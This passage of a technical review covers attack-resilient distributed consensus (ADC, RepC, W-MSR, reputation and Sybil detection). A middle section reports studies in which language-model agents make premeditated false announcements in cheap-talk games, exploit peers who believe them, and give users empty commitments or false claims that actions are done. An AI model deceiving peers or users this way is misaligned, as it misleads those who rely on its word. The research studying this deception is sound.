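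The threshold has weaknesses. It depends on the largest disagreement in the whole network, which an agent that hears only its neighbours does not know. An undetected attack that drives estimates apart also raises the threshold, which makes further false data easier to hide. In the published formula, the error bound grows by a constant factor at every step, so the test should become more lenient the longer it runs.

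### False alarms and delay

A node can look for weaker attacks by accumulating evidence over many rounds, but it then has to decide how long to wait. Baba and Chattopadhyay treat this as *quickest detection*, in which the node minimises its average delay while keeping the probability of a false alarm below a chosen limit. They consider an attacker who starts adding random errors to one node's measurements at an unknown time. Because nodes share their estimates, the errors spread to honest nodes, so any node may be able to detect the attack and work out where it began.

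Each node keeps a running probability that the attack has started, and raises the alarm when this probability reaches a threshold. If ρ is the chance that an attack begins in any given round, the node updates the odds λ as follows:

λ(t) = L(t) × (λ(t−1) + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

where L(t) is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the latest data are under an attack than without one. The node does this separately for every possible victim and suspects the one with the highest odds.

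Suppose ρ is 1 percent, the attack begins in the first round and every round brings the same likelihood ratio. The node then needs this many rounds to raise the alarm:

| Likelihood ratio per round | False-alarm limit of 10% | False-alarm limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 rounds | 13 rounds |
| 1.1 | 43 rounds | 66 rounds |

A stricter limit delays detection by four rounds for a conspicuous attack and 23 for a subtle one, and the false data continue to circulate in the meantime. The calculation also requires a model of the attacker's strategy. For unknown strategies, Baba and Chattopadhyay therefore use a different test, which fits the most plausible attack to a window of recent data. Even with a known strategy, their nodes have to approximate, for instance by treating the neighbours' estimates as independent of one another.

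### False data that leave no residual

A patient attacker can keep every falsehood below the threshold. If nodes in the four-node example tolerate residuals of up to 0.5, D can add 0.4 to its correct value in every round. This raises the average of the four nodes by 0.1 per round, or by 10 after 100 rounds, without causing an alarm. A shrinking threshold would limit the damage. If it started at 0.5 and fell by 10% per round, D could move the average by no more than 1.25 in total. But where honest measurements are noisy, the threshold can't shrink below the noise, or honest nodes would soon flag each other as faulty.

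A false starting value leaves no residual if the node then follows the rule, as when D reads 12 but announces 50. More links or better filters would not help, because an honest D with a reading of 50 would send the same messages. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that such a lie shifts the final value by the size of the lie multiplied by the node's influence on the result, here 38 × 1/4 = 9.5. The method of Zheng and colleagues also misses the lie, because it begins with all nodes exchanging their starting values, which it assumes are true. Trimming works better in this case, bringing the nodes to 13 instead of 21.5.

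Pasqualetti and colleagues suggest checking the starting values against a range judged plausible in advance. If the nodes assumed that no reading could exceed 40, they could reject D's 50, but they would also reject a correct reading of 50 from a sensor next to a fire.

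## Comparing an announced plan with what follows: the ADC protocol and language-model agents

Nodes that share no known update rule can still check whether their neighbours keep to announced plans. *Predictive & Trust-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Renganathan, Mondal and Tsourdos, 2025) uses this idea in a consensus method called the Anticipatory Distributed Coordination (ADC) protocol. Agents already exchange plans in distributed model predictive control, where each robot or vehicle plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. But Renganathan and colleagues say that those agents accept their neighbours' data without checking them. An ADC agent compares each neighbour's new plan with that neighbour's previous plan.

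### How an ADC agent turns plans into weights

In every round, each agent sends its neighbours T numbers: its present value and its forecasts for the next T−1 rounds. Agent i then does the following for each neighbour j:

1. It compares j's new plan with the one from the round before. The two plans have T−1 rounds in common. For each of these rounds, j passes a test if the new number lies within a fixed distance of the old one, the *trust radius*.
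2. It scores the tests. A pass earns β^s, where s is the number of rounds ahead and β is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A failure earns zero. The last forecast in the new plan has no earlier counterpart, so it takes the score of the forecast before it.
3. It averages the T−1 test scores into a trust score for this round.
4. It averages j's trust scores over all rounds so far. The result is j's *commitment factor*, c_ij.
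5. It computes a weight for each number in j's plan:

w_ij(s) = c_ij g_ij(s) / Σ_r c_ij g_ij(r)

Here g_ij(s) is the score from step 2, and the sum runs over all T numbers in j's plan. Agent i then moves each number in its own plan towards the corresponding numbers in its neighbours' plans. Its new number is

x_i(s) + Σ_j w_ij(s) [x_j(s) − x_i(s)]

and the T new numbers form the plan it sends in the next round. Stored plans also have a second use. If j's message does not arrive, agent i can work with the forecast that j sent earlier.

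### Why the published formulas do not reward reliability

The commitment factor is the only part of the method that remembers a neighbour's record, and it has no effect on the weights. It is the same for every number in j's plan, so it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of step 5 and cancels. What remains only divides a fixed total of 1 among the numbers in j's plan. With T = 4 and β = 0.5, this gives the following results:

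| Neighbour's tests this round | Scores | Weight of its present value |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Fails only on its forecast for the next round | 1, 0, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Passes only on its present value | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| Fails all | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0/0, undefined |

A neighbour that changes its plans therefore gains influence over agent i's present value. The effect is larger with the settings Renganathan and colleagues use in their simulations, T = 15 and β = 0.99. The present value of a fully consistent neighbour then has a weight of 0.07, while that of a neighbour that has just rewritten all its forecasts has a weight of 1.

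Renganathan and colleagues write that the division makes each row of the network's weight table sum to one. This suggests they meant to divide by the sum over all neighbours, in which case commitment would count. Under the published formula, the weights from several neighbours can add up to more than one. In the fully connected four-node network with T = 4 and β = 0.5, three consistent neighbours get 0.5 each, so a node gives its own value a weight of −0.5. An honest D that started at 50 would move to −7, far below every starting value.

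The convergence proof has gaps too. It assumes that agents i and j give each other the same weight. But each agent's trust in the other depends only on the other's messages, so the two weights differ whenever one agent has kept to its plan and the other has not. The proof also requires nonnegative weights, and its theorem covers trust radii from 0 to 1, while the simulations use a radius of 3.

The argument that the sum of squared differences across all links can never rise fails even if the weights are symmetric. Suppose a hub holds 0 and has six neighbours, one at 1 and five at 0. If the hub and the neighbour at 1 give each other a weight of 1/2, both move to 0.5. The hub now differs from five neighbours instead of one, and the sum rises from 1 to 1.25.

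Renganathan and colleagues posted the paper on 14 July 2025 and withdrew it three days later, commenting that it needed more simulation results. They did not mention the formulas in the withdrawal notice or post a corrected version with it.

### What the simulations show

The simulated network had 20 agents and ran for 500 rounds. In one run, five randomly chosen agents updated their values at random from round 150 to round 350. In another, a quarter of the agents kept their values fixed from round 10 to round 100. Renganathan and colleagues report that the other agents lost trust in the attackers, that all agents reached agreement, and that an attacker needs at least T rounds to regain trust.

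This is weak evidence that the protocol resists attacks, because both attacks stop long before the run ends, and plain averaging would also bring the agents together once everyone follows the rule again. Renganathan and colleagues do not compare the two methods. They also do not state what the attackers announce, which determines whether stubborn agents lose trust. A stubborn agent that announces its constant value passes every test, so it can lose trust only if it announces a move but does not make it.

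### Consistency is not truth

Even with corrected formulas, the tests would measure only whether a neighbour is consistent, and a consistent neighbour can be wrong. In the earlier fully connected four-node network, with T = 4 and a trust radius of 3, A, B and C have heard nothing yet, so they announce that they will stay at 10, 12 and 14. D announces 50 for every round. As there are no earlier plans to check, the honest nodes take a plain average in the first round and move to 21.5. They have missed their forecasts by 11.5, 9.5 and 7.5, while D has kept to its plan exactly.

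Suppose the nodes now announce that they will stay at 21.5, and each weights its neighbours by the corrected formula. A gives B and C zero weight because they failed every test, and gives all its weight to D. B and C also give all their weight to D, so all three honest nodes jump to 50 in the second round, whereas plain averaging would have taken them only to 28.6.

Under plain averaging, A can protect its reputation by forecasting better only if it believes D's plan. It can then correctly announce 28.6, 34.0 and 38.0 for the next three rounds. If it instead expects D to start averaging like the others, it announces 21.5 and misses by 7.1. The honest sensor next to a fire also forecasts wrongly. It starts at 50, announces that it will stay there, then follows the rule to 21.5, so it fails the comparison with its announcement even though its residual is zero.

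The tests expose a node that announces 12 and sends 50, or one that changes its plan erratically. Gradual changes can escape them because each test compares only two successive plans. With a horizon of 15 rounds, a node revises each forecast up to 14 times before the round arrives. If every revision stays within the radius of 3, the final value can differ from the first forecast by as much as 42 without any test failing.

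Renganathan and colleagues' formula for trust does not use the agent's own values, although they sometimes describe a trustworthy neighbour as one that stays close to those values. Two honest agents that disagree can therefore still trust each other, but agreement with other nodes does not make a neighbour's claim more credible.

### Agents that say "stag" and hunt hare

Language-model agents, whose messages and decisions come from a large language model, often tell each other what they intend to do. They share no update rule that a peer could use to predict their next move, so a natural check is to compare what they announce with what they do. Researchers study this in games with *cheap talk*, meaning announcements that are not binding and do not themselves change anyone's payoff.

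*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) uses a four-player Stag Hunt. If all four players hunt stag, each earns 10 points. A player who hunts hare always earns 3, and one who hunts stag while anyone else hunts hare earns nothing. In each of five rounds, every agent broadcasts one word, sees the others' words and then chooses what to hunt. Its prompt includes the full history of words, actions and points. The liar is a script that always broadcasts "stag" and hunts hare. El Mir and colleagues call it Byzantine, but in the terms used for consensus networks it is malicious, because it sends everyone the same word.

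The table shows how often the other agents hunted stag, over 20 games for each condition:

| Liars in the group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One that hunts hare half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

Almost every agent believed the announcement once. After that, Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare for the rest of the game, while Qwen and Llama usually kept trying for stag. Mixtral and DeepSeek earned 2.42 points per round, compared with 0.45 for Qwen and Llama. In one game, after four rounds of losses, Qwen noted in its reasoning that one player had consistently hunted hare, but it took the group's cooperative words as a possible sign of growing trust and hunted stag again. Evidently, some models can recognise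 a false announcement and still fail to discount it.

A liar does more damage in this game than in a consensus network, because three players cannot hunt the stag without the fourth, while a node that averages can drop D's value and use the rest. Most of the models also date from 2024.

How agents treat announcements also depends on the prompt. In a test with no liar, El Mir and colleagues told agents in a ring that they could see only their two neighbours' messages, and the agents chose stag 35 percent of the time. When they hid the other players' messages without telling the agents, the agents chose stag 100 percent of the time. They attribute the difference to agents reasoning about players they cannot see. However, the first prompt also included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said and a question about whether it was safe to cooperate, and the second omitted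 the number of players. Either change could account for part of the effect.

### Lies planned in advance

The liar in the Stag Hunt was scripted, whereas *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often language models themselves depart from announcements. Nine models were given the rules of six one-shot games, a list of what the other players had announced and an announcement attributed to the model itself. Across groups of three to five players, the models chose an action different from the one in their attributed announcement in 56.6 percent of cases on average. For most of the models, the reasoning usually did not acknowledge that this broke a promise.

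Because the experimenters wrote the announcements, the figure measures how often models break a promise assigned to them, not how often they misstate their own intentions. Many of the departures were harmless. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone suffers a large loss unless at least one player volunteers, which lowers that player's own payoff. If two players have announced that they will volunteer, one can stand down and keep the higher payoff without hurting the group. Shi and colleagues class this as a win-win deviation, as opposed to a selfish one, in which the player gains and the group loses.

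In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the models write their own announcements. Five agents played each of the same six games for ten rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement after seeing those of earlier speakers, and then chose an action. Comparing the three stages separates *premeditated* broken announcements, which already differed from the private plan, from *impulsive* ones, in which the agent announced what it had planned and then did something else.

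In groups made up of a single model, the rate of broken announcements depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 percent of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, where players split a restaurant bill equally and each gains by ordering the expensive dish. It broke 15.3 percent in Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from zero in Weakest Link to 61.9 percent in the Volunteer's Dilemma, and Llama-4-Maverick's ranged from 10.2 to 98.6 percent. An agent's reliability in one kind of task therefore gives its peers little reason to trust it in another.

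Where agents broke most of their announcements, more than 90 percent of the breaches were premeditated, except for GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where only 4.5 percent were. Shi and colleagues say they do not count a deviation as premeditated if the action matches neither the plan nor the announcement, but their formula counts it. This discrepancy matters only in games with more than two possible actions, and the conditions they single out for the highest rates all have two.

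Agents can break most of their announcements without exploiting one another. In the Diner's Dilemma, groups of Llama agents broke 98.4 percent of their announcements by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. They earned 2.99 points each per round, close to the 3.00 they would earn if everyone always ordered the cheap dish. GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements at nearly the same rate, but they all ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.00.

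In mixed groups, some agents exploited others. When a single Llama agent played this game with four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 points per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced it, but the others ordered the expensive one whatever Llama announced. Speaking last, after seeing every other announcement, did not help Llama because it acted as if the announcements were true. The gap in points appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

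When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, both models announced the cheap dish in the first round but ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they announced the expensive dish and ordered it. The agents' trust scores for each other rose from about 1.3 to about 4.0 out of 5, although every agent still earned 2.00 points. Like D, which always announces 50, the agents gained trust by announcing a harmful action and carrying it out.

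### Measuring the distance between two plans in words

ADC agents compare the difference between two numbers with a trust radius. A similar difference can be measured in games, where an agent that announces a catch of 5 fish and takes 3 is off by 2. But Shi and colleagues treat any difference as a broken announcement, so taking 4 fish instead of 5 counts the same as taking none.

Similarity of wording is a poor measure of whether two plans in ordinary language match. "I will deploy the update after the tests pass" and "I will deploy the update before the tests pass" differ by one word, but a peer that relies on the tests needs to tell them apart. Different words can also announce the same action, as when the agents in the Stag Hunt used "commit", "pledge" and "together".

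A better way is to extract the commitments from each plan and compare those. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, take a format for this from earlier work on software agents. It records six things:

- who owes the action (the debtor);
- to whom (the creditor);
- the condition under which it falls due;
- the action itself;
- what would release the debtor;
- the time window.

Tang and colleagues use the format to judge single promises, but it could also help compare two plans. Suppose an agent promises a peer to run the tests by noon, send the logs and leave the database alone. Its next plan moves the tests to three o'clock, still includes the logs and does not mention the database. A simple measure of the distance between the plans would be the share of commitments changed or dropped, here two out of three.

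Such a count gives a three-hour delay the same weight as dropping a promise not to touch the database. The distance should therefore depend on how much a change would harm the creditor. In the games, Shi and colleagues can calculate that harm from the payoffs. Outside the games, the creditor has to specify in advance which changes it can tolerate, much as an ADC agent chooses a trust radius.

Extracting promises also introduces errors. Tang and colleagues use a language model to find promises in an agent's messages and tool calls, then apply fixed rules to decide whether the agent could carry them out. They checked the results against 400 human labels. Agreement on the overall outcome was 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the system raised false alarms more often than it missed failures. A peer that acted on every detected breach would therefore penalise some agents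 that had kept their word.

### Telling a justified change from a broken promise

When an honest A announces 10 and moves to 21.5, its neighbours can use the known rule to confirm that the change was justified. Peers of a language-model agent cannot recompute its decision, but they can examine the terms of its promise and what happened between the promise and the action.

Tang and colleagues examine whether the agent could have kept the promise at all. A chatbot that offers to remind a user tomorrow, but runs only when the user writes, has made what they call an *empty commitment*. They sent 293 requests of this kind to four small open-weight models. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, 45.9 percent of replies contained an empty commitment or falsely claimed that the action was done. A larger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in 4.4 percent of replies, although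 it also served as the judge. These promises went to users, but a peer with information about an agent's tools could apply the same check and detect an empty commitment when the agent makes it. A record of plans and actions would reveal the failure only after the deadline.

If the agent has the right tool, a call to it in the same turn is better evidence than the promise alone. The checker looks only for a call to a suitable tool and does not compare the call's details with the promise, so a reminder set for the wrong day would pass.

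If the agent could keep its promise, peers can use the format to check for a breach. No breach has occurred if the condition never arose, the creditor released the agent or the deadline has not passed. Otherwise, the agent should justify its failure to act by citing an event that happened after the promise, that other agents can confirm and that bears on the promised action. It should also have reported the change before its peers relied on the old plan.

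One of the Stag Hunt games shows why the timing matters. In the first round, the scripted liar broadcast "stag" and hunted hare. In the second, Mixtral broadcast "commit" and then hunted hare, explaining that the liar's past behaviour made stag too risky. Hunting hare was sensible, since stag would have earned nothing. But the risk doesn't excuse the broken announcement, because Mixtral knew about the betrayal before it broadcast "commit" and saw only cooperative messages afterwards. If it had broadcast "hare", the other two agents would have known that hunting stag could not succeed.

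An agent's private plan, if it has one, can settle some of these cases. If the agent wrote beforehand that it would announce the cheap dish and order the expensive one, later events cannot justify the change. But an impulsive deviation may be either a reasonable response to the other players' announcements or unreliability, and the three-stage comparison does not distinguish the two. Peers also would not normally see the plan. Shi and colleagues caution that the plans are text the model generated and may not reflect the process that led to its choice. An agent that knew its peers would read its plans could write them to match its announcements.

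## Scoring neighbours by their distance from the rest: the RepC algorithm

A node that cannot predict its neighbours' values or check their plans can still compare the values with one another. W-MSR sorts them and discards the extremes. RepC, the algorithm in *A Discrete-time Reputation-based Resilient Consensus Algorithm for Synchronous or Asynchronous Communications* (Ramos, Silvestre and Silvestre, 2021), uses the comparison to set weights. A neighbour whose value lies far from everyone else's counts for less in the next average, because RepC treats closeness to the majority as a sign of honesty.

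### How a node computes the scores

With all values on a scale from 0 to 1, node i does the following in every round k:

1. It scores each neighbour j by one minus the mean distance between j's value and the values of the whole group, meaning i and its neighbours:

s_ij = 1 − (1/n_i) Σ_v |x_j − x_v|

where n_i is the size of the group.

2. It rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
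3. It replaces a score of zero by ε^(k+1), where ε is a number between 0 and 1. Ramos and colleagues use 0.1 in their examples.
4. It sets its own score to 1 and takes an average of all the values, with the scores as weights.

In the fully connected four-node network, the starting values 10, 12, 14 and 50 become 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 1. Node A then computes:

| Node | Scaled value | Mean distance | Score | Weight after steps 2 to 4 |
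|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 (own value) |
| B | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 | ε |

If D keeps sending 50, its weight falls from ε to ε² to ε³. The sum of these weights is finite, so the honest nodes stop short of 50.

RepC also needs the limit F on the number of bad nodes. Step 2 above is for F = 1. In general, a node subtracts the F-th lowest score and treats any negative result as zero. It counts equal scores only once, so F really limits the number of different false values. With F = 1, two bad nodes that both send 50 share the lowest score and both lose their influence, whereas they would defeat W-MSR. But if one of them sends 51, the other no longer has the lowest score and keeps a positive weight, so the three honest nodes drift to 50.

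### Scores that lag one round behind

In the published formulas, a node weights each round's values by the scores it computed from the previous round's values. The first average has no earlier scores, so every value has a weight of 1. D's starting value therefore counts in full, and A, B and C move to 21.5, as under plain averaging. With ε = 0.1, they end at 22.5.

This is a good result by Ramos and colleagues' standard. Their attack model treats every starting value as legitimate because an invented one can't be detected. Under this model, the correct answer is 21.5, the average of all four starting values, and RepC comes closer to it than W-MSR, which ends at 13. If D is an honest sensor next to a fire, RepC preserves the full influence of its reading.

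The lag causes a large error if D begins honestly. Suppose D's true reading is 12 and it sends 50 from the second message on, which the attack model allows. D gets the top score for sending 12, and that score is then used to weight the 50. B jumps to 29.3, and A and C jump to 24.3, while plain averaging would give only 21.5. The honest nodes settle at 26, although all four true readings lie between 10 and 14.

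A node can avoid this by applying the scores to the same values it computed them from. Ramos and colleagues' program may have done this. In one of their examples, five fully connected agents start at 1, 0, 3, 1.2 and 2.5. An unweighted first average would take them all to 1.54 at once, but the reported result without an attack is 1.489. When nodes apply the scores this way, the attack that begins at 12 moves the honest nodes only to about 12.1.

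The table compares the final values of A, B and C in the original example, where D sends one constant value:

| D always sends | W-MSR | RepC as published | RepC with immediate scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.00 | 22.53 | 13.40 |
| 14 | 13.17 | 12.95 | 13.14 |
| 11 | 11.21 | 11.50 | 11.14 |
| 10 | 10.83 | 11.05 | 10.86 |

With immediate scoring, RepC does about as well as trimming and is similarly weak against false values that look ordinary. For example, when D sends 11, C, an honest node that holds 14, gets the lowest score in the first round.

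### Three guarantees and their assumptions

Ramos and colleagues state three results:

- **Exponential convergence.** The change in any node's value from one round to the next is at most λ^k, with λ = 3/(N+1). Here N is the size of the smallest group and has to be greater than 3. In the four-node network λ is 0.6, so the changes should fall below a thousandth of the starting range within 14 rounds.
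- **No false accusation.** If an honest node's score for a neighbour tends to zero, that neighbour is under attack.
- **Detection.** If an attacked node's value stays different from the value on which the honest nodes agree, its scores tend to zero.

RepC assumes that more than half of each honest node's group is honest and that the honest nodes form a connected network. It assumes that an attacker sends the same value to all neighbours, does not alter starting values, and cannot invent nodes or change links. The proofs also require each attacked node's value to settle eventually, although the simulations include attackers that send random noise. The detection result further requires that there are at most F attacked nodes.

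The convergence proof in the 2021 version has two inequalities the wrong way round. First, it bounds the change in a rescaled score by the change in the original score, but rescaling divides by the gap between the highest and lowest scores, which is at most 1, so it enlarges changes. In the example, where the gap is 0.45, a change more than doubles. Second, the proof replaces the sum of a node's weights in a denominator with the number of its neighbours, as if the sum were at least that large, although no weight exceeds 1. The algorithm may still converge at this rate in many networks, but the proof does not establish it.

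### When nobody lies

Unless all scores are equal, rescaling sets the lowest to zero, however small the differences are, so some node scores zero even when all nodes are honest.

In the example of the two triangles, one holding 10 and the other 14, every node's group consists of three equal values and the value of its partner in the other triangle, so the partner always gets the lowest score. With the published formulas and ε = 0.1, the first, unweighted average brings the triangles to 11 and 13. After that, the partners' weights shrink so fast that the values stop at 11.07 and 12.93. With immediate scoring, they stop even further apart. Plain averaging would have brought all six nodes to 12.

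This network meets all the stated assumptions, yet every node's score for its honest partner tends to zero and the honest nodes never agree. The claim of no false accusation therefore does not hold in general. Ramos and colleagues derive it from a lemma that a neighbour either reaches the common value or ends with a score of zero. The lemma does not imply that only attacked nodes can end with zero, since two honest nodes that stop listening to each other also end with zero.

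A narrower result holds when the honest nodes converge to one value and all attacked nodes converge to another. If an honest node has at least one attacked neighbour, the scores it gives its honest neighbours tend to 1 and those it gives its attacked neighbours tend to 0, because the attacked neighbours rank last. The result does not cover nodes without attacked neighbours.

*A resilient continuous-time consensus method using a switching topology* (Ramos, Silvestre and Aguiar, 2022) adapts the algorithm to continuous time. The values move smoothly towards each other, and the scores are recomputed only at certain moments. Until the next recomputation, each node uses only the values from the neighbour or neighbours with the top score. This removes the need to choose F. However, in the two-triangle example, the first recomputation would cut all links between the triangles, and their values would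 stay apart. The detection theorem covers only attackers that all approach one common value different from the honest one. In simulations on 30 networks of ten agents, this version ended closer to the correct value than trimming with F = 1, but the attack was designed to do the most harm to trimming. In a separate example, each method faced its own worst undetectable attack, and trimming again let the attacker shift the result further.

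Two papers from 2025 combine resilience with privacy. *Reputation-based resilient consensus with privacy guarantees* (Ramos, Pequito and Silvestre, 2025) has agents add noise to their values so that nobody can determine an individual contribution, and analyses how much this reduces accuracy. Some loss is to be expected, since noise moves honest values apart and the scores measure that distance. *Average consensus with resilience and privacy guarantees without losing accuracy* (2025) aims to avoid the loss.

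### Giving the score a memory

Ramos and colleagues call their score a reputation, but like trimming it carries nothing over from earlier rounds.

*Reputation-based Method to Deal with Bad Sensor Data* (Silvestre, 2020) combines distance with each contributor's record. People use a mobile app to report the direction of a forest fire, often with poor compass or GPS readings. The estimator discards the reports furthest from the other recent ones, and a contributor's reputation is one minus the share of their reports discarded so far. When the estimator judges new reports, it gives more weight to their distances from reputable contributors' reports.

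In Silvestre's test case, six of the ten sensors had maximum errors of between 45 and 100 units, while the other four had errors of at most 0.5. The mean error was 13.61 with plain averaging and 9.08 with trimming, and Silvestre reports a smaller error for the new method. The method can work without a majority of good sensors because the bad sensors' errors are scattered, so their readings do not agree with each other. If six attackers reported the same false position, they would look like the reliable group.

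Huang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Reputation-Based Byzantine-Resilient Vector Consensus without Prespecified Fault Bounds*, add a memory to RepC itself. Their algorithm, A-RepC, works with lists of numbers as well as single values. In each round, a node takes the median of its neighbours' values, measures each neighbour's distance from it, and adds this distance to a running total:

L_ij(t) = λ L_ij(t−1) + distance

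The forgetting factor λ lies between 0 and 1. The totals determine the weights, and a neighbour with a sufficiently large total gets a weight of exactly zero. With λ = 0.8, the steady deviation needed to exclude a neighbour is a fifth of what it would be without memory.

A-RepC also avoids having to rank one neighbour last, because its weights depend on the size of the deviations and not on their order. In the two triangles, with the sensitivity Huang and colleagues use in their first experiment, a node would at first give its partner 33 percent of the weight it divides among its three neighbours. A-RepC needs no limit F either, but its guarantee is weaker than RepC's. Under further conditions on the settings, the honest nodes end within a bounded distance of each other, and exact consensus is certain only if the bad nodes always stay far enough away.

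Huang and colleagues compared these algorithms, including RepC and W-MSR, neither of which they had designed. In a network of 50 honest and 10 bad nodes, where each bad node kept a random starting value, all methods converged at similar speeds and stayed close to the average of the honest nodes' starting values. RepC identified some of the bad nodes but could distort the scores of nodes with no bad neighbours, as in the two triangles.

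The second experiment ran on ten real devices connected by Wi-Fi, six of them bad. Two sent random values. The other four sent each neighbour's last message back to it, so they appeared to agree, but added 100 to one coordinate every tenth round. Only A-RepC converged. W-MSR and RepC both ran with F = 1 although one honest node had two bad neighbours, so the test was not fair to either. But RepC also scored badly at two nodes where F was correct, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its lack of memory. They were testing their own method, and W-MSR has no guarantee when applied to each coordinate separately, as it was here.

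### A patient attacker and an unreliable detector

Han, Krummacker and colleagues (2022), in *Trust-Awareness to Secure Swarm Intelligence from Data Injection Attack*, examined how a node should raise and lower trust scores when it has only an unreliable detector. They simulated 100 mobile agents that search for a target and share their distances to it. The detector missed half of the false reports and flagged 5 percent of the correct ones. Each agent started with a trust score of 0.5 and was marked as an attacker if its score fell below 0.382.

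Of the update rules compared, the most successful added 0.05 to the score after each report that passed and halved the score after each flagged one. All four rules with a memory quickly reduced the share of honest agents marked as attackers. When attackers lied in half of the rounds, only the halving rule was clearly better than the raw detector at finding them. When they lied in a tenth of the rounds, which was still enough to mislead the swarm, no rule was clearly better, and each missed more than 85 percent of the attackers. The halving rule missed them because one flag lowers a fully trusted agent's score only from 1 to 0.5, which is still above the threshold, and ten passing reports restore it.

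Raising the threshold would catch more attackers but also flag more honest agents. Han and colleagues therefore also use the score to reduce an agent's influence before the score falls below the threshold. In one version, the swarm divides each reported distance by the agent's trust score, so an agent with low trust has to claim to be much closer to the target before the others follow it. This doesn't work against an agent that reports a distance of zero, because zero divided by any score is zero.

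### Asking other nodes about a neighbour

A node's own evidence about a neighbour may be thin, and other nodes may have seen more. Liu and Baras (2014), in *Using Trust in Distributed Consensus with Adversaries in Sensor and Other Networks*, let nodes pass on their trust in each other. Each node first keeps a local score for every neighbour, based on how often the neighbour has behaved normally or badly. Old observations fade, and the bad ones can fade more slowly. (The score is the mean of a Beta distribution, a standard way of turning such counts into a probability.)

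Liu and Baras offer three rules for deciding whether a neighbour behaved normally in a round:

- Its value is not too far from the others. A node computes each neighbour's mean squared distance from the group and flags those above a multiple of the median.
- It has not moved away from the node's own previous value.
- The values it reports having received match what the node itself heard from the same senders.

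They warn against using rank alone, as RepC does, because near convergence the neighbour that deviates most may well be honest. Their multiple of the median does not fully solve this. In the two triangles, the partner's figure is three times the median whether the triangles are 4 apart or 0.004, so any multiple below three flags an honest node. The second rule also always passes a node that keeps sending 50, because that node never moves away.

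To judge D, node A then averages its other neighbours' opinions of D, weighted by A's trust in each of them. The nodes repeat this until the opinions settle, and use the resulting trust values as weights when they next average the data. But repeatedly averaging opinions can fail in the same way as repeatedly averaging values. A node that always reports "no trust" in an honest neighbour pulls all the other opinions towards its own.

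Liu and Baras protect against such false reports by adding a few *headers*, extra nodes that are trusted in advance and better secured. Headers are anonymous, so an attacker does not know which nodes to target, but honest nodes cannot recognise them either and may trust them only partially.

In simulations with seven nodes, one of them bad, honest nodes that relied only on their own evidence drifted towards a bad node that sent a constant value before they excluded it. They failed to detect a bad node that added random or fixed errors to its correct values. When the honest nodes shared their opinions about which nodes to trust, they detected all of these attacks, and the constant one much sooner.

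Liu and Baras then removed links until the network had a connectivity of 2, below the classical minimum of 2F+1 = 3. A header sent opinions about two of the nodes to two others, which assigned it a trust of 0.5. The honest nodes still detected the bad one and agreed. This is consistent with the classical limit, which concerns the worst possible attacker, whereas the simulation used one attacker that sent a constant value and one that added random noise. Pasqualetti and colleagues had shown that a connectivity of 2 is enough to identify a single node that misbehaves without planning a worst-case attack. The header also supplied evidence over links that the connectivity figure does not count.

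The algorithm in *Trustworthy distributed average consensus* (Hadjicostis and Domínguez-García, 2025) also removes the contributions a bad node made before it was excluded. It is guaranteed to converge to the average of the trustworthy nodes' values, which is 12 in the four-node example. Nodes can assess their neighbours using information from two hops away, which they need only occasionally.

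## Evidence about a neighbour that does not come from its messages

The methods described so far compare a neighbour's messages with other messages, with a prediction or with an earlier plan. In many networks, a node can also learn about its neighbours without relying on what they send. A robot's camera may show that a neighbour is not where it claims to be, or a receiver may measure the direction a radio signal comes from. This kind of evidence about a neighbour's honesty is called a *trust observation*. The classical limits on the number of bad nodes were derived for nodes that have only messages, so they do not apply to a node that also has trust observations.

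In *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems*, Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2021) name cameras, lidar, radar and wireless signals as possible sources of evidence about a neighbour. Their theory works with any source that gives a node a number between 0 and 1 for each message it receives. The number may be wrong for a single message, but its mean must be above 1/2 for honest senders and below 1/2 for malicious ones.

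### One attacker posing as many nodes

Radio signals are useful against the *Sybil attack*, in which one attacker poses as many nodes. Suppose D in the fully connected four-node network also sends messages as D2 and D3, and all three identities send 50. Under plain averaging, D's share of each average rises from a quarter to a half. W-MSR with F = 1 discards one of the 50s but includes the other two in the average.

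Raising F does not solve the problem, because D can always invent one more identity. Once D has invented enough identities to outnumber the honest nodes, majority votes and scores based on distance from the group also fail, because the honest nodes look like the outliers. Signatures do not help unless someone controls who gets a key, because D can sign for each identity with a different key.

Yemini and colleagues describe a method from earlier work by Gil and co-authors for detecting the false identities. When a message comes in, the receiver measures how much signal strength arrives from each direction. These profiles are very similar for messages from the same transmitter, so D, D2 and D3 look alike whatever names they use. The receiver turns the comparison into a single number. Gil and co-authors showed, by analysis and in experiments, that this number is close to 0 for a false identity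 and close to 1 for a real one.

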